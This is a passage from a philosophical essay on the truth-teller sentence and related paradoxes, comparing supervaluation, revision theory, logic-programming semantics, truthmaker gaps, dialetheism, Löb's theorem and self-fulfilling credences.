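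In the second formulation, whatever is in X at the start stays in X. If X starts empty, this version reaches the same least fixed point as supervaluation under the second condition in the table. But it reaches a different kind of fixed point if X starts with K₁ ∨ K₂. That disjunction is then "true", although neither disjunct is and no logical or arithmetical reason supports it.

K still has no value in the least fixed point on either version, and K ∨ ¬K is still true on both. The correction matters more for the objection about disjunctions. On the first version, a disjunction without a true disjunct has to follow by proof from sentences that are true on Kleene's rules, which is a much better justification than merely being there from the start. A supervaluationist who wants that safeguard has to give up some true generalizations.

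Another response changes the logic of the precisifications. Dopico (2025), in *Supervaluations, truth, and intutionistic logic*, replaces two-valued precisifications with models of intuitionistic logic, the logic of constructive mathematics. Each model is a series of points at which more and more sentences may become true, and "A or B" holds at a point only if A or B holds there. One of the resulting theories makes a disjunction true only when one of its parts is true. That theory avoids the objection, but K ∨ ¬K can no longer be true while K is unsettled, and supervaluation was introduced to make such sentences true.

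The remaining case is "If K then K", which is valid in intuitionistic logic but undefined on Kleene's rules. Stern (2024), in *Adequate conditionals and Kripke's theory of truth*, gets a similar combination by allowing precisifications that still have gaps. A conditional is true if its second part is true on every admissible precisification where its first part is true. This makes "If K then K" true. Stern leaves K ∨ ¬K to Kleene's rules, under which it is not true. Stern also gives up the principle that one can always replace a sentence A by "A is true" inside a longer sentence. The account is still attractive for anyone who thinks that K needs a value before "K or not K" can be true.

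### What separates K from L

The supervaluational least fixed point contains neither L nor K, nor the negation of either. The two sentences again differ only from other starting points. With consistent precisifications, if X contains K or ¬K at the start, the jump keeps it, just as on Kleene's rules. But if X contains L or ¬L, the jump replaces it with the other. So some other fixed points contain K, but no consistent one contains L.

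The difference does show up in the least fixed point in one way. The instance of the truth schema for K, T⟨K⟩ ↔ K, is true on every precisification. The instance for L is false on every precisification, because L is true on exactly those that don't contain it. So a supervaluationist has to accept "It is not the case that L is true if and only if L" as a definite truth, whereas on Kleene's rules that sentence has no value.

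### Revising a guess

Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta independently developed the revision theory and both published it in 1982. Nuel Belnap also contributed that year, and his 1993 book with Gupta is the standard account. The theory begins with a *hypothesis*, a complete guess at which sentences are true. One then evaluates every sentence as if the guess were right, and the sentences that come out true form the next hypothesis. In Gupta's view, learning the word "true" means learning "a rule that enables us to improve on a proposed candidate" for the set of truths.

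Each revision takes one step of the familiar reasoning about K and L. The hypothesis that K is true leads back to itself, and so does the hypothesis that K is not true. The hypothesis that L is true leads to the hypothesis that L is not true, which leads back to the first.

| Sentence and first guess | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K: true | true | true | true | true |
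| K: not true | not true | not true | not true | not true |
| L: true | not true | true | not true | true |
| L: not true | true | not true | true | not true |
| K ∨ ¬K: not true | true | true | true | true |

Every stage uses two-valued logic, and L is never both true and not true at the same stage. The contradiction in the ordinary reasoning about L comes from combining consecutive stages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth*, Gupta and Belnap read the "if and only if" in the truth schema as the kind used in a definition. The schema defines "true" partly in terms of itself, and such a definition gives a rule for passing from one hypothesis to the next.

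As in Kripke's construction, some sentences may settle only after a limit stage. One example is the claim that every sentence in the series W, T⟨W⟩, T⟨T⟨W⟩⟩ and so on is true. At a limit, any sentence whose value has stopped changing keeps that value.

A sentence is *stably true* in a sequence of revisions if it is true at every stage from some point on, and *categorically true* if it is stably true in every sequence. The definitions for "false" are parallel. W is categorically true, and so is E, which becomes true within two revisions from any start. L is not stable in any sequence. K is stable in every sequence, but it is true in some and false in others, because revision never changes the value that the first hypothesis gave it.

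### How much depends on the limit stages

L has not stabilized by the first limit stage, and the rule of revision doesn't determine its value there. Herzberger makes every sentence that hasn't stabilized false at a limit. Gupta originally restored the value each had in the first hypothesis. In their book, Gupta and Belnap allow either value and consider every resulting sequence.

The choice can have strange effects. Suppose there are two separate liars, L₁ and L₂, and one starts out true and the other false. Under Herzberger's rule both are false at the first limit, and from then on they change value together. "L₁ if and only if L₂" is then true at every later stage, although the two sentences are unrelated. Aladdin Yaqūb, who wrote another 1993 book on the revision theory, calls such results artifacts. Supervaluation avoids them. John Burgess proved in 1986 that no supervaluational fixed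 point contains this biconditional.

In *Revision without revision sequences*, Rivello collects further criticisms. A long sequence of revisions is hard to see as improvement when a later limit stage can undo what an earlier one seemed to settle. The set of stably true sentences is also more complex than the set of supervaluational truths, and the standard axioms of set theory leave some questions about it unanswered.

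These are serious problems for a general theory of truth, but most of them don't affect K. Revision never changes K's starting value, so every limit rule preserves it, and one step from each starting value is enough to work out K's behaviour. The worry about improvement still applies, because revising a guess about K always returns the same guess, which gives no reason to think that either guess is better than the other.

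### Two methods, the same finding about K

Rivello shows that supervaluation and revision are more closely related than they appear. A supervaluational jump amounts to taking every hypothesis that fits the current truths, revising each once, and keeping what the results have in common. Rivello proposes revising each hypothesis through all the finite stages and keeping the sentences that settle at the same value for every hypothesis. The process then repeats from this new set of truths, so there is no need to choose a limit rule.

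The extra revisions help with a puzzle of Gupta's. Consider three sentences:

- A₁: B is true.
- A₂: B is not true.
- B: At most one of A₁ and A₂ is true.

A₁ and A₂ contradict each other, so they can't both be true. B must then be true, which makes A₁ true and A₂ false. Revision follows the same steps. Whatever the first hypothesis, exactly one of A₁ and A₂ is true after one revision, B is true after two, and all three sentences have their final values after three. Kleene's rules leave all three without a value in the least fixed point, because each can get a value only after another does. According to Rivello, Gupta found that every form of supervaluation Kripke considered also fails on some variants of the puzzle. Rivello's method solves all four variants that Gupta discussed.

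Further revisions never settle K, because it keeps whatever value the initial hypothesis gives it, and different hypotheses give it different values. The two methods can give different results for other sentences, but both leave K unsettled in the same way.

### No fact, or a fact relative to a start?

A supervaluationist who follows McGee says that the facts leave K unsettled. Gupta and Belnap hold that K is neither categorically true nor categorically false, which is a claim about all the sequences of revisions together. They would not call K neither true nor false, and they don't assign it a value. K stays true if it starts out true and stays not true otherwise, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comments that this "is all that the concept of truth leaves us with".

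This restraint rests on the *supervenience of semantics*, a principle that the encyclopedia traces to Michael Kremer. Under this principle, the empirical facts and the meanings of words other than "true" together fix which sentences are true. For example, the colour of snow fixes the truth value of "Snow is white". If the principle is right, two worlds can't differ only in that K is true in one and false in the other. Kripke's theory seems to violate the principle if all his fixed points are equally acceptable, but not if one of them, such as the least, is the correct one. Gupta and Belnap satisfy it by holding that the facts fix the rule of revision, which is the same whichever hypothesis one begins with.

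Yaqūb rejects the principle. He argues that the truth conditions of some sentences can't be stated without mentioning truth, so those conditions can hold or fail only in a world where some set of sentences already counts as true. A process of revision needs an initial set, and if every sentence is either true or false, K inherits its value from that set. Yaqūb concludes that "truth in a bivalent language is not supervenient". On this view there is a fact about whether K is true, but only relative to the initial set.

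Yaqūb shows that revision can't begin without a hypothesis, but not that English has one. English speakers never chose a starting set of truths that includes or excludes K, and Yaqūb doesn't think any starting set is privileged. Without a privileged set, saying that K is true relative to a set that includes it only repeats the assumption. So for K as a sentence of English, it seems better to say that there is no fact about its value than that there is a relative one.

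The relative reading is more useful when there really is a starting point. Suppose the newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a bank run by making a first guess and then repeatedly replacing its current guess p with f(p), the probability of a run if it announced p. From 0.3 it moves to about 0.25 and eventually settles at 0.1. From 0.7 it moves to about 0.72 and eventually settles at 0.9. The program actually makes this first guess, so someone who knew it was 0.7 could predict the final forecast of 0.9. The first guess would explain why the AI announced 0.9, but it would not be a reason to prefer 0.9 to 0.1 unless there was also a reason to start at 0.7.

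## Accounts on which there is a definite answer

On one view, K is false because nothing outside K supports it. Other philosophers say that K is true or false but nobody could find out which, that it is both true and false, or that it makes no claim at all. All these accounts have trouble explaining why K should have the status they give it. A similar sentence, "This sentence is provable", does have a definite answer. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that it is provable, and therefore true.

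### False by default

Logic programming has the clearest version of the first view. A logic program is a list of rules of the form "head if body", and a *semantics* determines which statements are true given the rules. The counterparts of K and L are programs with a single rule about a statement p. The rule is "p if p" for K and "p if not p" for L.

One way to interpret a program is to assume that its rules give the only ways for a statement to be true, so that "if" becomes "if and only if". The result is called the program's *completion*. The completion of the first program is p ↔ p, which has two models, one with p true and one with p false. The completion of the second is p ↔ ¬p, which has no models. The two completions have the same form as the truth schema's instances for K and L, respectively.

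*Epistemic Foundation of Stable Model Semantics* compares three other popular semantics and orders them by how much they settle. The Fitting semantics, which settles the least, follows Kripke's stages. A statement becomes true once some rule for it has a true body, and false once every rule for it has a false body. In both programs, p never becomes true or false.

The well-founded semantics also makes a statement false if it belongs to an unfounded set. *SLT-Resolution for the Well-Founded Semantics* defines a set of statements as *unfounded* if every rule for any member of the set either contains a condition that has already failed or requires some member of the set to be true. In "p if p", the set containing only p is unfounded because the only rule for p requires p, so p is false. In "p if not p", that set isn't unfounded because the rule requires p not to hold, and p stays undefined.

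*Justifications for Logic Programs under Answer Set Semantics* gives a construction that alternates between a cautious estimate of what is true and a generous one, and reaches the same results. For "p if p", even the generous estimate leaves p out, so p is false. For "p if not p", the cautious estimate always leaves p out and the generous one always includes it, so p never gets a value.

The stable-model semantics starts with a guess about which statements are true, and uses it only to evaluate conditions containing "not". One then derives whatever follows from the rules, starting with no statements already derived. The guess is a *stable model* if the statements derived are exactly those guessed. The revision theory returned the guess that K is true unchanged, but under the stable-model semantics the guess that p is true fails, because the rule "p if p" yields p only if p has already been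 derived.

| Program | Completion | Fitting | Well-founded | Stable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p if p | two models | undefined | false | one, with p false |
| p if not p | no model | undefined | undefined | none |
| p if q, q if p | two models | both undefined | both false | one, with both false |

Default falsity is clearly right for many ordinary programs that contain loops. Suppose a program works out which towns can be reached by road from the capital. Ashby and Burley are connected only to each other, so the program contains the rules "Ashby is reachable if Burley is" and "Burley is reachable if Ashby is". The completion allows both towns to be reachable, although no road leads to either from the capital. The well-founded semantics correctly makes it false that either town is reachable. *Abduction in Well-Founded Semantics and Generalized Stable Models* uses the same pair of rules,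 in the bare form shown in the table, to illustrate unfounded statements.

But the town example assumes that a town is reachable only if some route leads to it, so a town with no route is unreachable. *Hypotheses Founded Semantics of Logic Programs for Information Integration in Multi-Valued Logics* makes this kind of assumption explicit by combining a program with a hypothesis about its statements. The hypothesis that every statement is false gives the well-founded semantics, and the hypothesis that every statement is undefined gives the Fitting semantics. The rule "p if p" is the same in both, so p's falsity under the well-founded semantics comes from the hypothesis.

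The same hypothesis is hard to justify for K. Let q be the statement that K is not true. By the truth schema, q holds exactly when q holds, so "q if q" describes the situation as well as "p if p" did. If q is false by default, then K is true. A defender could reply that only truth needs support, and that a sentence can be untrue because it lacks support, as Ashby is unreachable because it lacks a road. This is a reasonable but additional assumption about truth, and someone who thinks K's falsity would also need support has no reason to accept it.

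The question "Will you answer yes to this question?" has the same problem. A program that says no unless it has support for yes will say no, and one with the opposite default will say yes. A designer could adopt either default as a convention.

### A truth that nothing makes true

In his 2001 book *Vagueness and Contradiction*, Roy Sorensen keeps classical logic and accepts that K is either true or false, but he denies that anything makes it so. Philosophers call whatever makes a sentence true its *truthmaker*, and a true sentence without one is a *truthmaker gap*. Either K or its negation is therefore a truthmaker gap, depending on which one is true. According to Patrick Greenough's *Truthmaker Gaps and the No-No Paradox* (2011), Sorensen thinks it is metaphysically impossible to know which one is true.

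On this account, K ∨ ¬K is true because one of its parts is true, so the usual objection to supervaluation doesn't arise. The account also doesn't require revising logic or restricting the truth schema for K. The obvious objection is that a truth with nothing to make it true is too strange to believe in. In an earlier paper, *Indeterminate Truth* (2008), which uses truthmaker gaps to explain indeterminacy in general, Greenough replies that groundless truths are considerably less strange than any theory that gives up the truth schema. This argument seems better for L than for K, since supervaluation leaves K unsettled but still makes K's instance of the schema true.

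Sorensen's larger aim is to defend *epistemicism* about vagueness, the view that a word like "bald" has a precise boundary that nobody can know. If some truths are unknowable because nothing makes them true, the unknowable boundary of "bald" looks less strange.

Paul Horwich has extended epistemicism to the liar, and Asay, in *Epistemicism and the Liar*, shows that this is much harder to defend for L than for K. If L has an ordinary truth value, its instance of the schema has to be false, because it equates L's truth with L's falsity. Horwich excludes that instance from his theory of truth because L is ungrounded. But K is ungrounded too, and its instance is a harmless tautology, so ungroundedness can't explain why L's instance fails.

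Horwich's explanation of why nobody can know L's value doesn't apply to K either. He says that the rules for using "true" and "not" incline us toward opposite answers about L, but K produces no such conflict. Asay concedes in a footnote that Horwich's separate explanation of vagueness seems to fit K, because in vague cases the rules for using a word give no answer at all. So K resembles a borderline case of baldness more closely than L does.

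If the rules for using "true" don't determine whether K is true, that explains why nobody could know its value. The only reason to think it has a value is the principle that every sentence is either true or false. Someone with strong independent reasons to accept that principle might tolerate a groundless truth, but others are more likely to treat K as a counterexample.

### The open pair

Sorensen's best argument for truthmaker gaps uses two sentences that go back to the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan:

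- N₁: N₂ is false.
- N₂: N₁ is false.

Sorensen calls this the no-no paradox, and Woodbridge and Armour-Garb (2005), in *Semantic Pathology and the Open Pair*, call it the *open pair*. The two sentences can't both be true, since both would then be false, and they can't both be false, since both would then be true. So if each has exactly one truth value, one is true and the other is false, but nothing indicates which. Treating sentences as false by default doesn't settle it. The corresponding logic program, "p if not q" and "q if not p", has one stable model in which only p is true and another in which only q is true, and the well-founded semantics leaves both undefined.

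The objection is that the two sentences are symmetrical. Each says about the other what the other says about it, so any reason to call N₁ true is an equally good reason to call N₂ true. *Symmetry and Paradox* argues from this that they should have the same truth value. Graham Priest, whom Woodbridge and Armour-Garb quote, calls the idea that their truth values differ "a manifest a priori repugnance".

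Sorensen can reply that the objection assumes something makes the true sentence true. Such a thing would presumably make the other sentence true as well, but if nothing makes the first one true, the two can differ in truth value. This reply is consistent, and symmetrical situations can have asymmetrical results, as when a pencil balanced on its tip falls to one side. But we can see which way the pencil fell, and we have no comparable way to find out which sentence is true.

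Symmetry also turns out to be less important than it first appears. Woodbridge and Armour-Garb alter the second sentence:

- C: D is false.
- D: If D is false, then C is false.

As before, C and D can't have the same truth value, but either could be the true one. If C is true and D false, D's "if" part holds and its "then" part fails, so D is false. If D is true and C false, D's "if" part fails, so D is true. The contents of the two sentences no longer match, so symmetry doesn't rule out different values, and we still have no way to choose. Anyone who uses symmetry to solve the open pair needs another solution here, whereas Sorensen can give the same account of both pairs.

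*Some Infinitary Paradoxes and Undecidable Sentences in Peano Arithmetic* (2016) extends the open pair to a room of people who each say "Someone else is wrong". They can't all be right, because then nobody would be wrong. Nor can two or more be wrong, because each of them would then be right that someone else is wrong. So exactly one person is wrong. In a room of a hundred people, we would know that 99 are right, but it could be any 99. The paper compares this arbitrariness to K's. On Sorensen's view, there would also be a fact about who is wrong, though a strange one, since all hundred used the same words in the same circumstances.

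A more technical objection uses sentences that mention truthmakers:

- R₁: R₂ has no truthmaker.
- R₂: R₁ has no truthmaker.

These two sentences can't both be false, since each would then have a truthmaker and so be true. They could both be true without truthmakers. Or one could be true and the other false, but then the true one must have a truthmaker, because the false one denies that it does. Sorensen can consistently say that both are true without truthmakers. But Woodbridge and Armour-Garb point out that the only apparent reason to say so is that it saves his account.

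They then construct a pair that doesn't allow that option:

- G₁: If G₂ is true, then G₁ is false and G₂ has no truthmaker.
- G₂: If G₁ is true, then G₂ is false and G₁ has no truthmaker.

Again, exactly one of the two sentences is true. Suppose it is G₁. Then G₂ is false, so its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. The "then" part consists of two claims. The first, that G₂ is false, is correct, so the second must be wrong, which means that G₁ has a truthmaker. By the same reasoning, if G₂ is the true one, then G₂ has a truthmaker. This time, a missing truthmaker can't be the reason we can't tell which sentence is true.

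These sentences are contrived, and none of them shows that anything makes K true or false. But they weaken Sorensen's explanation. If the same kind of indeterminacy can arise when the true sentence has a truthmaker, the lack of one may not be what causes K's indeterminacy. Greenough also rejects the account in his 2011 paper, arguing that it fails on strengthened versions of the open pair and of K. He concludes that the open pair is a form of the liar, which would deprive Sorensen of his precedent for vagueness.

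### Both true and false

Most logicians consider K odd but not paradoxical. Billon (2018), in *Paradoxical hypodoxes*, thinks it is nearly as paradoxical as L, and found only a few earlier writers who agreed, including Chris Mortensen and Graham Priest (1981). As Billon summarizes their argument, there is no proof that K is true and no proof that K is false, which gives us reason to think it is neither. But there is a proof that K is one or the other. The first step assumes that K couldn't have a truth value without a proof of that value. This assumption is plausible for a sentence that is only about itself, but Sorensen denies it.

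Priest is a *dialetheist*, meaning he believes that some sentences are both true and false. He uses a logic in which a contradiction doesn't imply every sentence. L is the natural example, since there is an argument that it is true and another that it is false. In 2009 Jc Beall, another dialetheist, suggested that K is also both true and false, though he called the claim "ultimately defeasible".

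The view has some appeal because whatever favors calling K true equally favors calling it false, and giving it both values treats the two values alike. It also lets a dialetheist handle K and L in the same way. But giving K neither value treats the two alike as well. And although the schema forces a dialetheist who thinks L has a truth value to give it both, K could just as well be only true or only false, so allowing "both" adds another possible answer without determining which is correct. Woodbridge and Armour-Garb make the same objection to Priest's treatment of the open pair. He can appeal to symmetry to say that N₁ and N₂ are each both true and false, but he has no such reason to say this of C and D, and he could equally well call one true and the other false.

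Another way to accommodate both values is Billon's proposal, in *My Own Truth*, that sentences like K always have a determinate truth value, but one that depends on the context in which someone assesses them. Two people could then disagree about K without either being wrong. This explains why calling K true seems as acceptable as calling it false. It is less helpful to someone still deciding what to call K, unless something about their own context favors one of the values.

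### No claim at all

A more deflating response is that K has no truth value because nobody who utters it has said anything. J. L. Austin wrote in 1950 that "it takes two to make a truth", meaning that a statement can't be about itself without being absurd. He thought this was as true of a statement about its own truth as of one about its own falsity. Laurence Goldstein later argued that some uses of such sentences don't express a *proposition*, which is what a person says by using a sentence.

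We can see the appeal by trying to work out what K says. If someone says "What Sophia said is true" and Sophia said that echidnas are mammals, we can replace the talk of truth with the claim that echidnas are mammals. Doing the same with K gives K again. Asay notes that this is a particular problem for Horwich, who thinks that the instances of the truth schema fully explain the meaning of "true". K's instance leads from K back to K, so it can't explain what "true" means there.

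Billon gives a mathematical comparison, in which someone tries to define three real numbers by these equations:

- a = 2a − 1
- b = b + b² + 1
- c = c

The first equation defines a number, because only 1 satisfies it. The second fails because no real number satisfies it, and the third because every number does. The definition of c doesn't specify a number, so nobody thinks c has a hidden value or wonders whether it is greater than 5. On the no-proposition view, K similarly fails to specify a claim.

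Self-reference alone can't stop K from making a claim, since "This sentence contains four words" does make one. A more serious difficulty is that sentences can be like K by accident. Jones and Nixon, for example, unwittingly form a truth-teller when they vouch for each other's remarks about Watergate. Jones meant something by his words, and his listeners understood him well enough to start checking. It would be surprising if he had said nothing just because of what Nixon happened to say. Goldstein can reply that the words keep their meaning and only this use of them fails to make a claim, but he would then have to accept that people often can't tell whether they have made one.

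Goldstein's argument for his view also has a gap, because it doesn't apply to C and D. He reasons that N₁ and N₂ would need different values for consistency and the same value for symmetry, and concludes that they have none.

The view works better for K than for L. Saying that L makes no claim invites the same objection as saying that L is neither true nor false. If K makes no claim, then K isn't true, but no contradiction follows. The only risk is concluding that K must therefore be false, since it appears to say that it is true, which leads back to default falsity.

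### The sentence that says it is provable

In 1952, Leon Henkin asked about a sentence of arithmetic that means "this sentence is provable". Let Σ be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and let □φ mean "φ is provable in Σ". Gödel's method yields a sentence H for which Σ proves H ↔ □H. Henkin asked whether Σ proves H or leaves it undecided.

At first H looks just like K. If H is provable, what it says is true, and if it isn't, what it says is false. Neither case leads to a contradiction, so either answer seems possible.

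Löb showed that H is provable. Halbach and Visser, in *The Henkin Sentence*, reduce his assumptions about provability to three conditions:

1. If Σ proves φ, then Σ proves □φ.
2. Σ proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. Σ proves □φ → □□φ.

Löb's theorem states that if Σ proves □φ → φ, then Σ proves φ. Σ proves H ↔ □H, so it proves □H → H, and by the theorem it proves H.

The theorem has a short proof. Suppose Σ proves □φ → φ. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence λ for which Σ proves λ ↔ (□λ → φ). In effect, λ means "If I am provable, then φ".

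1. Working inside Σ, suppose □λ. The third condition gives □□λ.
2. Since Σ proves λ → (□λ → φ), the first two conditions turn □λ into □(□λ → φ).
3. Combining □(□λ → φ) with □□λ gives □φ, by the second condition. We assumed that Σ proves □φ → φ, so φ follows.
4. Σ has now proved □λ → φ. This is equivalent to λ, so Σ proves λ, and by the first condition it proves □λ.
5. From □λ and □λ → φ, Σ proves φ.

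Löb's original argument dealt only with Henkin's sentence. A referee suggested the general theorem, and Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he had been the referee.

Applied to truth, the same argument would prove every sentence, including "Snow is green". With T in place of □, the full truth schema gives T⟨φ⟩ → φ for every φ, and T then meets all three conditions. Provability avoids this problem because Σ can prove □φ → φ only when it can also prove φ. A consistent theory of truth has to block the argument somewhere. In Kripke's least fixed point, for example, λ has no truth value when φ is "Snow is green". With the argument blocked, K can still take either value.

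H and K also differ in a less technical way. Whether Σ proves H depends on whether a certain finite sequence of formulas exists, and the axioms and rules of Σ settle that. We can suppose that no proof exists and notice no contradiction, but that doesn't make both answers possible. No comparable fact settles whether K is true. K's freedom to be either true or false therefore comes from the way truth works, and a sentence can affirm something of itself without having that freedom.

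By Löb's theorem, Σ proves every sentence that it proves equivalent to its own provability, however one constructs the sentence. All such sentences are therefore provably equivalent to one another and to 0 = 0. Gödel's sentence is also unique up to provable equivalence, because every sentence that Σ proves equivalent to its own unprovability is provably equivalent to the statement that Σ is consistent. By contrast, every sentence, true or false, is equivalent to its own truth.

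### Kreisel's refutable version

In 1953, before Löb's proof, Georg Kreisel answered that whether a Henkin sentence is provable depends on how one expresses provability. For a formula P(x) to express provability, he required only that Σ prove P(n) if and only if Σ proves the formula with number n. He found one such formula whose Henkin sentence is provable and another whose Henkin sentence is refutable.

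Henkin suggested a simpler way to get the refutable sentence. Let Bew(x) be an ordinary formula for "x is provable". Construct a term t that names the sentence "t ≠ t and Bew(t)". That sentence is refutable, because t is equal to itself. Now define a new provability formula:

Bew*(x): x ≠ t and Bew(x).

This meets Kreisel's requirement because it gives the same results as Bew for every sentence except the one named t, which Σ doesn't prove. But Bew*(t) is "t ≠ t and Bew(t)", the sentence that t names. That sentence therefore says of itself that it has the property Bew*, and Σ refutes it. Replacing "x ≠ t and" with "x = t or", and choosing t to match, gives a provable sentence instead.

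In a 1954 review, Henkin objected that such formulas don't express provability. One of them, for example, means "x is provable or is equal to t", which is a different claim even if it holds of the same sentences. Bew* also violates the second of Löb's conditions, which supports his objection. Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye (2023), in *Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics*, add that the self-reference is accidental, because t is already built into the formula. If Bew meets Löb's conditions, applying Gödel's standard method to Bew* gives a different Henkin sentence, which is provable.

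Kreisel's answer is hard to dismiss as a trick, because Halbach and Visser report that another formula meets his requirement and has a refutable Henkin sentence even when the sentence is constructed by the standard method. A notion of provability due to Solomon Feferman has infinitely many Henkin sentences, no two of them provably equivalent. So H has a definite answer because of the conditions that ordinary provability meets, and we can't assume that every similar notion meets them.

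Arithmetic can't define truth for all its sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity, so it has truth-tellers too. As Grabmayr and colleagues note, 0 = 0 and 0 = 1 are each equivalent to their own truth in this limited sense, so the equivalence alone doesn't determine whether a sentence is true. A particular truth-teller of this kind is still a definite claim about numbers. Whether the system proves it, refutes it or does neither can depend on how one assigns numbers to formulas and which method of self-reference one uses.

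Löb's theorem also settles what some self-predicting programs will do. Suppose a program searches through all the proofs in Σ until it finds a proof that it answers "yes", and then answers "yes". If it never finds one, it searches forever. Let Y be the statement that it answers "yes". If □ is an ordinary formula for provability, Σ proves Y ↔ □Y from the program's code. By Löb's theorem Σ also proves Y, so the program will eventually find a proof and answer "yes". An otherwise identical program that looks for a proof that it answers "no", and answers "no" when it finds one, will answer "no". Each program has a proof that its answer is correct, and the programmer determined the answer by choosing what the program searches for.

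## Beliefs and probabilities that make themselves true

K is true, false or has no value, but a belief can come in degrees. Philosophers call a person's degree of confidence in something a *credence*, which ranges from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). If a credence affects the thing it is about, several credences might each be correct once someone holds them, or none might be.

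### A climber and a traveller

A climber in the Alps can reach safety only by jumping across a chasm. If he is confident, he will take a proper run-up, and if he has doubts, he may stumble. Suppose his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Hilary Greaves published a version of this example, now known as Leap, in 2013. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, describes it as a probabilistic truth-teller. The response function is f(p) = p, as it was for the controller that copied the announced probability, but here p is the climber's credence, which he doesn't have to announce.

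In an all-or-nothing version, the climber is certain to succeed if his credence is at least 0.5 and certain to fail otherwise. The only correct credences are then 0 and 1. This version is closer to K, which also has two consistent values.

The counterpart of L is a case called Passport, from Campbell-Moore's *Indeterminate Truth and Credences* (2021), a chapter of *Modes of Truth*, edited by Nicolai and Stern. If a traveller's credence that he will remember his passport is at least 0.5, he gets on with other things and forgets it. If his credence is lower, he worries about the passport and remembers it. He knows this about himself, so with a credence of 0.2 he can work out that he will remember, and he should be certain of it. But if he were certain, he would forget, so his credence should be 0, and then he would remember.

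This can happen even when the credence has no causal effect. Another traveller stands at a crossroads, wondering which way her hotel is. She knows that she is such a bad navigator that if her credence in "left" is at least 0.5, the hotel is on the right, and otherwise it is on the left. Her credence doesn't affect where the hotel is, but it is evidence of the hotel's location, and she has just as much trouble settling on a credence.

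Passport has the same response function as the controller that switched the lamp on only for forecasts below 0.5, so it too would have a correct answer if there were no sudden jump. Reaber suggests in *Rational Feedback* that such jumps may not occur in real life. In his examples, a mind reader measures someone's credence and sets the chance accordingly, and a mind reader who measures inexactly can't respond to a tiny difference in credence with a large difference in chance. Smoothing the jump in the all-or-nothing Leap still leaves correct credences near 0 and near 1, with another in between. So a little imprecision gives the counterpart of L a correct answer, but still leaves the counterpart of K with more than one.

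### Revising a whole set of credences

Campbell-Moore proposes that the traveller's credence can be indeterminate, much as supervaluation leaves L's truth value unsettled. She represents an indeterminate credence by a set of numbers, called a credal set, instead of a single number. Each number in the set is a precisification, one way of making the credence sharp. If a person's credal set is {0.2, 0.3}, it is indeterminate whether their credence is 0.2 or 0.3, but their credence is definitely not 0.9.

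Her account starts with a *revision function* ρ. If a person has credence x, then ρ(x) is the credence they should move to after reflecting on having x. For Passport, ρ(x) is 1 when x is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A sharp credence x undermines itself if ρ(x) differs from x, so every sharp credence in Passport undermines itself.

To revise a credal set C, one revises each member separately and collects the results:

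R(C) = {ρ(x) : x is in C}.

If the traveller's set is {0, 1}, revision turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the set is stable even though neither of its members is. No other set is stable, because revision in Passport produces only 0 and 1, and each leads to the other.

Sets also preserve information that we would lose by saying only that a person has no definite credence. Campbell-Moore describes a golfer who is 99% sure that she faces an ordinary shot with a 50% chance of success. She thinks there is a 1% chance that she is in a case like Passport, where she will miss if her credence in success is at least 0.5 and succeed otherwise. Her credence should be 0.505 if it is below 0.5, and 0.495 if it isn't. The only stable set is {0.495, 0.505}. It is indeterminate which of these credences she has, but her credence is definitely very close to one half.

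### Spring, and a repair

Sometimes no set is stable under R. In a case called Spring, a person knows that she is always overconfident in a certain kind of situation, but also that a credence of 0 would be wrong. For example, let ρ(0) = 1 and ρ(x) = x/2 for every other x.

Suppose revision left some credal set C unchanged. Revision never produces a credence of 0, so C can't contain 0. It halves every other credence, so after one revision no member of C is above 1/2, after two none is above 1/4, and so on. Since C stays the same throughout, its members would have to be above 0 but smaller than every fraction in this series. No number meets both conditions, so C would have to be empty.

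Campbell-Moore fixes this problem by adding limits. The *closure* of a set contains its members and every number that a sequence of its members converges to. Take the set {0, 1, 1/2, 1/4, …}. Revising its members gives {1, 1/2, 1/4, …}, which lacks 0. But these numbers converge to 0, so taking the closure adds 0 and restores the original set.

She proves that for any revision function R, there is a non-empty set C for which closure(R(C)) = C. The proof starts with the set of all credences, then repeatedly revises every member and adds the limits. The sets can only shrink. After infinitely many steps, the next set consists of the credences that belong to all the earlier sets, and the process continues from there. Without the added limits, the sets might have no member in common, as happens in Spring. But the space of credences is compact, so a shrinking series of non-empty sets that contain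 their own limits always has a common member. The process therefore ends at a non-empty set.

The theorem also covers credences in many propositions at once, including infinitely many. Campbell-Moore can require these credences to obey the laws of probability for finitely many alternatives, but she can't require them to obey the addition rule for infinitely many, because a limit of credences that obey that rule may violate it.

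Her final definition doesn't require a set to contain all its limits. A credal set is *non-undermining* if

R(C) ⊆ C ⊆ closure(R(C)).

Under the first half, revising a member never leads outside the set. Under the second, each member either results from revising some member or is a limit of such results. The table lists her verdicts, including one for Promotion, another of Greaves's cases. In Promotion, Alice's insecure boss promotes her with a chance of 1 − x if her credence in being promoted is x.

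| Case | Revision function ρ(x) | Stable sharp credences | Non-undermining credal sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport | 1 if x is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | none | only {0, 1} |
| All-or-nothing Leap | 0 if x is below 0.5, otherwise 1 | 0 and 1 | {0}, {1} and {0, 1} |
| Leap | x | all | every non-empty set |
| Promotion | 1 − x | 0.5 | {0.5}, {0.2, 0.8} and any other set that contains 1 − x whenever it contains x |
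| Spring | 1 if x is 0, otherwise x/2 | none | only {0, 1, 1/2, 1/4, …} |

The process in the proof leads to the set {0, 1} for both Passport and the all-or-nothing Leap, even though 0 and 1 replace each other in Passport and each stays as it is in Leap. Its result therefore doesn't distinguish the counterpart of K from the counterpart of L. As with Kripke's least fixed point, one also has to look at where other starting points lead.

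The definition is permissive. In Promotion, it allows {0.2, 0.8}, although Alice could have a credence of 0.5 and be right about her chances. Campbell-Moore offers non-undermining sets only as candidates for a rational response. The 0 in Spring also seems unsupported, since no credence in the set leads to it. The main reason to include it is that the theorem requires it.

### Whether a set can be the right answer

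Reaber has a more basic objection to using credal sets in these cases. Philosophers usually recommend credal sets for people who don't know the chances, but in his examples the person knows exactly what chance would result from each state of mind. If the mind reader also has a definite response to every imprecise credence, then a person with an imprecise credence knows the exact chance and has no excuse for not matching it.

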